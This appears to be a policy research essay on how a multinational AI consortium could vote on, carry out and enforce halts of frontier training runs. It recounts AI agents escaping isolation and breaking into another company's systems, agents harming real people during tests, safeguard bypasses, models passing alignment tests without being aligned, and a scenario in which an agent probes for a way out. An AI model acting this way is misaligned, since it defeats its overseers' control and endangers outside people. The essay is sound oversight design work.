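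Setting the right voting threshold still helps. Across four checking tasks, Li and Hai reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority rule to 52.50 by basing the number of votes required on how harmful each kind of mistake was. When they also accounted for shared errors, the loss fell only to 50.77. Nobody has measured how closely government delegates' judgements are related. A consortium can make those judgements more independent by giving several members the means to run their own tests.

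**Conflicts of interest.** A member with money in the project may vote to continue whatever the tests show. If four of the nine members do this, a majority vote can stop a dangerous run only when all five others recognise the danger, which happens 17 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold to two votes restores most of the lost chance of stopping. A member with a rival laboratory at home may instead want the joint one to sit idle, and two such members would justify raising the threshold to four. The founders would need to know which kind of interest to expect, and it could change during the project.

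Members' interests also affect how much evidence a unanimous vote provides. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that if someone may have captured a panel of judges, for instance with bribes or threats, a unanimous conviction is less trustworthy than one with some dissent. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an institution whose rules reflected this. By the same reasoning, nine votes to continue from members who have all invested in the run are weaker evidence of safety than nine independent votes.

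**Weighted votes.** If one member has more than half of the votes, as the United States would in the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, the chance of a correct stop by simple majority is the same as that member's alone, 0.7. If a halt also required five of the other eight founders to agree, the chance would fall to 0.56 at best.

A share below half can have nearly the same effect. Suppose ITER weighted votes by members' contributions, giving Europe 45.6 per cent, and a simple majority could halt the work. With the same chance of 0.7 for each member, the council would stop a real danger 73 per cent of the time. This is lower than the 87 per cent with equal votes because the extra votes give Europe's judgement more weight without giving the council more information.

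A veto over halts does the most damage because it caps the chance of a correct stop at 0.7, however few votes the rule requires from the other members. A treaty can give a member a veto without using the word. *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026) reports that amendments at the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, which in practice lets the United States block them.

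### Why members may not vote honestly

Members who want only to make the right decision may have a reason to vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. In that case, the others have presumably seen signs of guilt, and their combined evidence outweighs one juror's doubts, so that juror has a reason to vote to convict too.

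If everyone reasons this way, a unanimous guilty verdict doesn't show that every juror saw evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested the theory with groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. But the theory predicted the groups' verdicts less accurately than it predicted individual votes.

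The nine-member example shows how the temptation depends on the rule. Assume that each member expects the others to vote honestly:

- **Nine votes to stop:** A member who has seen no danger can change the outcome only if the other eight have all voted to stop. The odds of danger would then be about 19,000 to 1, so the member should vote to stop too.
- **One vote to stop:** A member who has seen a danger can change the outcome only if the other eight have seen nothing. The chance of danger would then be about 1 in 93,000, so the member should stay silent.
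- **Three votes to stop:** A member's vote matters only if exactly two others have voted to stop. A member who has seen a danger would then put its chance at about 1 in 210 and should vote to stop. One who has seen nothing would put it at about 1 in 4,400 and should vote to continue.

Under the three-vote rule, members therefore do best by voting honestly. Members' silence under the one-vote rule is more worrying, because several might see the same danger and each assume it was a false alarm.

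Sah and Stiglitz had concluded that members would vote honestly whatever the threshold, as long as each was right more often than wrong. But they compared only two ways of voting, with one's evidence or against it. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors could also ignore their evidence.

A consortium's founders might choose unanimity out of habit. In the same review, which is informal and drew partly on conversations with language models, rosehadshar reports that among about 300 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use it. A frontier AI consortium could well be both small and concerned with security. The review also describes a rule that reverses the effect of unanimity. Arbitration rulings at the World Trade Organization take effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject them. If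 a consortium applied this rule to halts ordered by its technical staff, any one member could keep a halt in force.

### Acting alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when each member of a group can act without the others. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet with aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the plan, and that opinion is likely to be too favourable.

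If each of N members has probability p of wrongly judging a harmful plan to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In the nine-member example, each member misses a real danger with probability 0.3. If any member could train the model alone, the chance that at least one would do so despite the danger is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 0.96. This is the same as under the nine-vote rule, because training stops only if all nine members recognise the danger.

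A consortium could end up with that rule by accident. Suppose its treaty lets three votes stop a run, but every member keeps a copy of the saved state and has enough computers to continue. A halt works only if no member resumes the run on its own computers. If members ignore one another's warnings, the chance of actually stopping a dangerous run falls from 0.996 to 0.04. Control over the copies can therefore matter more than the number of votes the treaty requires.

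Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote among everyone able to act. They acknowledge that such a vote could favor going ahead, because people who thought the plan was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. An AI consortium could have the same bias if the governments most worried about the technology declined to join.

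They also concede that people who defied the majority brought about much of what we now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that acting alone usually does more good than harm. That may be true of ideas and inventions whose damage others can repair, but it is a weak argument for letting one member continue a run that could cause irreversible harm.

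The curse also applies to vetoes. If any member can block a plan, the member with the least favourable opinion of it decides, and the group will abandon too many good plans. In the nine-member example, if one vote is enough to stop a run, the group stops 61 per cent of safe runs.

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker objection to letting one member veto a run than to letting one member proceed alone, because a mistaken veto is easier to undo. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can undo the result, although it can still waste resources and lead people to keep reversing each other's actions. A consortium can resume a halted run from its saved state, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model.

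A lone veto is also easier to justify if the stop it imposes is short. In the example, the one-vote rule becomes the best choice once a missed danger does about 93,000 times as much harm as a needless stop. If the ratio is only 1,000 to begin with, a needless stop would have to do 1/93 as much harm to reach that point. So if a full needless stop wastes three months, one member should be able to impose a pause of about a day, provided that a day is long enough for the others to check the warning and vote.

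## A procedure for stopping a training run

A government delegate might hear about a danger hours after an engineer at the computing site first saw it. A consortium should therefore let the people closest to a training run stop it, and ask its members afterwards whether to restart it. As a halt gets longer, more senior people should have to decide about it:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they can do | If they do nothing |
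|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Any qualified staff member | Halt the run | The run continues |
| 8 hours | Safety staff | Release the run, if they can show that the alarm was false | The run stays stopped |
| 5 days | Governing board | Vote to resume the run | The run stays stopped |

The exact times are examples. Most of the ideas come from Hastings-Woodhouse, who designed them for a project under the US government alone. In that project, the president could order a halt and Congress could give the board legal powers. A consortium has no president or Congress, so it must write these powers into its treaty and its agreements with the countries that host its computers.

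The table specifies who may stop a run, which is only one of the four questions Perez asks about stopping AI systems. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but missing, the cases involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. A consortium that trains agents needs both the technical means and the authority to stop them.

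### The first minutes

Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a run at once by telling a point of contact, a senior colleague on a rota who would carry out the instruction without asking anyone else. The point of contact would not interact with the model during a shift, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A consortium would need a point of contact on duty at every computing site, day and night.

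Other industries give junior staff similar powers. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a fault. But the escalator accident in Somerville showed that people may not use a power they have, so staff need practice. CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence warnings, cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour in its first year. The State Department regularly practices delivering these messages, aiming to do so in under ten minutes. A consortium's drills should stop an actual training run, because a rehearsal on paper would not reveal a broken shutdown mechanism like OpenAI's.

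The halt must also stop whatever the model is doing elsewhere. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test. They reached the internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. A duty officer should therefore stop the training computation, cut off the agents' network access and revoke their passwords. Outsiders also need a way to reach the duty officer, because they may notice an escape first.

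A member government could also ask for a halt. If it offers no technical evidence, the halt should lapse after a day unless safety staff find such evidence or two other members support the halt.

### False alarms and sabotage

If many people can stop a run, some will stop it for no good reason. Suppose 200 people have the power and each raises one false alarm every four years, for a total of 50 a year. If each alarm stops the run for an hour, the laboratory loses 0.6 per cent of its computing time. If ten of them last the full eight hours, it loses 1.4 per cent. Both figures leave out the work lost since the last saved state, but the total loss is still small. If every alarm had to wait five days for the board, 50 alarms would stop the machines for 250 days a year.

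Sabotage is a more serious objection, because a rival government could recruit an employee to halt the run repeatedly. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. An alternative is to let staff only request a halt, which a compliance or risk team would have to consider quickly. That would make sabotage harder, but Hastings-Woodhouse considers it more cautious to let all staff halt the run immediately, since nobody can rule out a danger that develops within hours or minutes.

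A consortium can keep the power to halt a run immediately and make it harder to abuse. It could record who called each halt and require a second person to support another halt on the same evidence. An insider who wanted to slow the project could also corrupt data or code, which would be harder to notice than calling a halt in front of colleagues.

People may instead stay silent to protect their careers. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, by Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), proposes a power to block military uses of AI research, with triggers fixed in advance, a right of appeal and protection against retaliation. Staff who stop a training run need similar protection. In a consortium, many would be on loan from their home governments, so the treaty should forbid members from recalling or punishing anyone for calling a halt in good faith.

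### The first hours

Within an hour, the person who called the halt should write down what happened. Safety staff then have the rest of the eight hours to look for an innocent explanation, such as a faulty sensor or a test that somebody forgot to announce. They can let the run resume if they find one, but not merely because they doubt that the danger is real.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require increasingly senior approval to prolong a pause, but does not specify what happens if the officials fail to respond. Keeping the run stopped by default closes that gap, but it also puts pressure on the reviewers to find an excuse for restarting. Restarting should therefore require two signatures, one from an evaluator whom the project does not employ.

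The reviewers should not be responsible for delivering the model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the people who estimate risks from those who manage them, because managers have to weigh a risk against the drawbacks of avoiding it and may come to underestimate the risk.

Nobody should delete anything during the review. Perez found no AI governance instrument that fully specifies what to preserve after a stop. At a minimum, the consortium should keep the latest saved state, the monitoring logs and any messages the agents exchanged. Engineers may later restart from an earlier saved state, but the newer ones are evidence of what went wrong.

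### The board's vote

If safety staff cannot show that the alarm was false, only the board can restart the run. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority. In a consortium of nine, requiring seven votes to resume would let any three members keep the run stopped, which was the rule that worked best when all nine members were honest. Danger is more likely once an alarm has survived review, which is an argument for letting just two members block a restart. But two members with rival laboratories could then keep the project closed indefinitely.

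Each member should have one vote, however much it pays. Each should state in writing, before seeing the others' answers, whether its own advisers have found a danger that the proposed repair would not remove. The run resumes if seven members report no such danger. A member that does not answer does not count towards the seven.

An episode from 2026 suggests what the board should ask for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. It committed to tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designed tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made these changes and could resume most evaluations. The conditions were specific enough for an outsider to check, although AISI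 set them and judged its own compliance.

The other episode followed the American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order, and restored access in stages, according to Perez. A consortium could combine the two approaches and require that:

1. the engineers have found the cause, and somebody outside their team has reproduced the fault;
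2. the repair works in tests that the engineers did not use to develop it;
3. the monitoring system would now catch the same behaviour sooner;
4. the run restarts in stages, at first without network access.

This is a safety case for one repair, which is more realistic to demand than a complete safety case for a very advanced model. If the engineers haven't found the cause after 90 days, the board should have to choose between a new repair plan and formally abandoning the run. If it cannot agree, the run stays stopped, but every member will have had to state a position.

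### Planned hold points

Emergency halts depend on someone noticing a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore adds planned checkpoints, where the technical team must present a safety case even if nothing seems wrong: before pretraining, after pretraining, before staff use the model internally, and before it gains access to more systems or data.

A long period of reinforcement learning could fall between two of these checkpoints. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A consortium could add a check each time a model's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, grows by a set factor. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's policy has used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's factor would require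 six checks, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

Most of these checks could be reports to the board that need no vote. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for reporting an ability well below the threshold for halting the run, so that the board has time to prepare.

### What the board would know

The evidence available to such a board in 2026 was weak. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) said that there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. But it is hard to tell whether training has improved the behaviour or only taught the models to pass the tests.

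In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

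METR's second review, in November, covered the risks of AI automating AI research and drew on much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A consortium should expect similar disputes about its own thresholds, even among people with good access to the evidence.

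Monitoring is also becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of these properties were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

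A lack of monitoring alerts is poor evidence that a run is safe, and the board should not accept it as a reason to skip a hold point. Members also need to test the model themselves. The project should have no right to redact what evaluators tell the board, though it may have good reasons to keep some findings from the public.

### Making a halt hold in several countries

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes disconnecting the data centres from outside networks for security. They could not then be shut down remotely, so someone at each site would have to carry out an order to stop a run. If one run used sites in several countries, those sites would have to exchange data, so the consortium could not isolate them completely.

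Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop it at every site. Each host country would also have to promise not to make its site keep running after the consortium orders a stop. If a country with half the machines broke that promise, it might continue the run at half speed, and a run with 60 days left would take 120. EFAI had published no rules on this at its launch.

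Special chips could make a halt harder to defy. In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with a built-in security processor that enforces a set of rules. States would approve the rules with digital signatures. One option is to require signatures from at least k of the n states for each new set of rules. Each approval would expire, and the chip would then lock or fall back to restricted use.

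In their example, an approval lasts three months, so many training runs could finish before it expired. A consortium would need approvals that last closer to a day. If seven of nine members had to renew permission daily, any three could stop the run by refusing, and a site that ignored the duty officer could continue for at most 24 hours. Restricted use might still allow small computations, which would let safety staff examine parts of the halted system.

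Expiring approvals also give members leverage over one another. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approver had to sign, one could threaten to shut down everyone's chips unless the others met its demands. They suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. But in a consortium, making extensions easy would also weaken the power to stop a run.

A consortium could not depend on such chips in 2026. Aarne and Petrie described them as a proposed technology and thought the restricted fallback would be very hard to build into early versions. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to build a "pause button" for large training runs, but they concede in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that some of the mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

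Even finished chips would need inspection. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors thoroughly tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips. A single tampered chip may be enough to smuggle out a model, and their chance of catching it would be only 0.1 per cent.

The consortium must therefore also guard the saved state and the weights. After a halt, staff should encrypt every saved state and divide the key among the members, as MacAskill proposes for model weights. Standard cryptography can split a key among nine holders so that any seven can rebuild it, matching the seven votes needed to resume training, while six together learn nothing about it. Members that wanted to test the halted model would do so at a secure site, without removing a copy.

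This protects only the copies the consortium knows about. Inspectors can confirm that a stored file has not changed, but they cannot prove that nobody copied it before the halt. It also does not protect the weights during the run, when people with access to the machines may be able to steal them.

### The pacing plans of autumn 2026

AI companies were meanwhile discussing how to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September with a plan in three steps:

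1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to Perez. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the plan would not replace an emergency procedure.

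Embedded evaluators could still be useful in a consortium. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. A consortium could partly meet this objection by letting its evaluators halt a run, which would make their findings harder to ignore.

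In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in November, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Under the proposal, the government could also block internal training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

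According to the same essay, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic delayed training for six weeks mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but did not stop its research, and the delay probably gained little time. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

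Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by only about four months. The delays are this short because researchers would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their estimates don't independently support Lifland's.

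The delay may still have been useful despite these forecasts, because six weeks may be enough to fix a particular security weakness, whatever happens to the overall pace of AI. A consortium should decide what a halt is for. Containing one faulty model only requires stopping that run and any copies, but gaining time for safety research would also require limiting other experiments and its researchers' use of existing models.

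### Leaving the consortium

A member that loses a vote may want to leave and continue alone. The treaty could include these exit terms:

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Notice | Twelve months in writing. The member keeps its vote until it leaves but loses access to weights at once. |
| Debts | The member pays its share of everything the consortium committed to before the notice, including the cost of guarding stored models. |
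| Weights | The member takes no weights, saved states or parts of the key. |
| Rival runs | For two years, the member may not fund or host a training run larger than the consortium's largest. It may never train from the consortium's weights. |
| Disputes | An arbitration tribunal decides, and no party can refuse to take part. |

The last term fills a gap in ITER's treaty, which requires a departing member to pay but gives no tribunal automatic power to collect. When a member leaves a group of nine, the remaining eight should replace the divided key. The new key should require six parts to rebuild, so that any three members can still block a restart.

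Aarne and Petrie's analysis of international agreements helps to explain the terms on weights and rival runs. They imagine two blocs that can cooperate or race. Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one bloc leaves first, cooperation is stable when:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the leaver wins < 1

Suppose staying is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and an unrestrained race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Leaving then pays only if the leaver has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. A member that took the weights might have an 80 per cent chance, so leaving would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and it would leave. Without the weights, its chance might be 60 per cent, so leaving would be worth 0.81 and it would stay. But if winning were worth 2, even a member without the weights would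 gain by leaving (2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08). Exit terms can discourage a member tempted to race, but probably not one that expects an enormous prize.

The ban on rival runs would be the hardest to enforce. A government with several AI companies at home is unlikely to promise to restrain them all, so the draft covers only runs that the state funds or hosts. A limit based on the amount of computing is easy to state, but Al Ramiah and colleagues note that better algorithms gradually make any fixed limit obsolete.

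Strict exit terms are fair only if members can object without leaving. Leaving is also a poor way to stop a dangerous run, because the run may finish long before the twelve months' notice expires. Worse, it removes the members who saw the danger. Three of nine members have enough votes to keep a run stopped, but if they leave, the other six, who have seen nothing wrong, will restart it.

Members should therefore be able to order their own tests, attach a written dissent to a decision and decline to supply staff or machines for a particular run. They could also ask for an outside review. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a panel of three, ideally from outside an employee's chain of command, examines that employee's technical objection.

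### From an alarm to a vote

Suppose nine states are training a model at three sites. On the 41st day, the model is undergoing reinforcement learning, and the engineers save a checkpoint every hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:10 | A monitor reports that an agent has tried to reach an address outside its test environment. |
| 02:14 | An engineer asks the duty officer for a halt. |
| 02:17 | The duty officer orders all three sites to stop and cuts the agents' network access. |
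| 02:19 | Two sites confirm. At the third, the automatic shutdown fails. |
| 02:26 | A technician at the third site stops the machines by hand. |
| 03:10 | The engineer files a written account. |
| 09:30 | Safety staff find eleven earlier attempts in the logs. They cannot call the alarm false, so they inform all nine members. |
| Wednesday to Friday | Three members run their own tests on the halted model at a secure site. |
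| Saturday, 10:00 | The board holds its first vote. |

The engineers propose to block the network route that the agent tried to use and to resume from the state saved at 02:00 on Tuesday. Six members report no remaining danger. Two report that in their tests the model still looked for a way out whenever a task was impossible. The ninth does not answer. Resuming needs seven votes, so the run stays stopped.

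The engineers then find that some training tasks rewarded the model for getting around obstacles. They replace those tasks and roll the model back to a checkpoint saved six days before the alarm, earlier than the first recorded attempt. An outside team reproduces the fault in the original model and finds no sign of it in the repaired one.

The board votes again at 15:00 the following Thursday. Eight members report no remaining danger, but one still objects and attaches its reasons to the decision. The members supply their parts of the key, and the run restarts that evening, without network access for the first 48 hours. The halt has lasted nine and a half days, and the engineers must repeat six days of training. Under simple majority rule, the six votes on Saturday would have restarted the run with the fault still in it.
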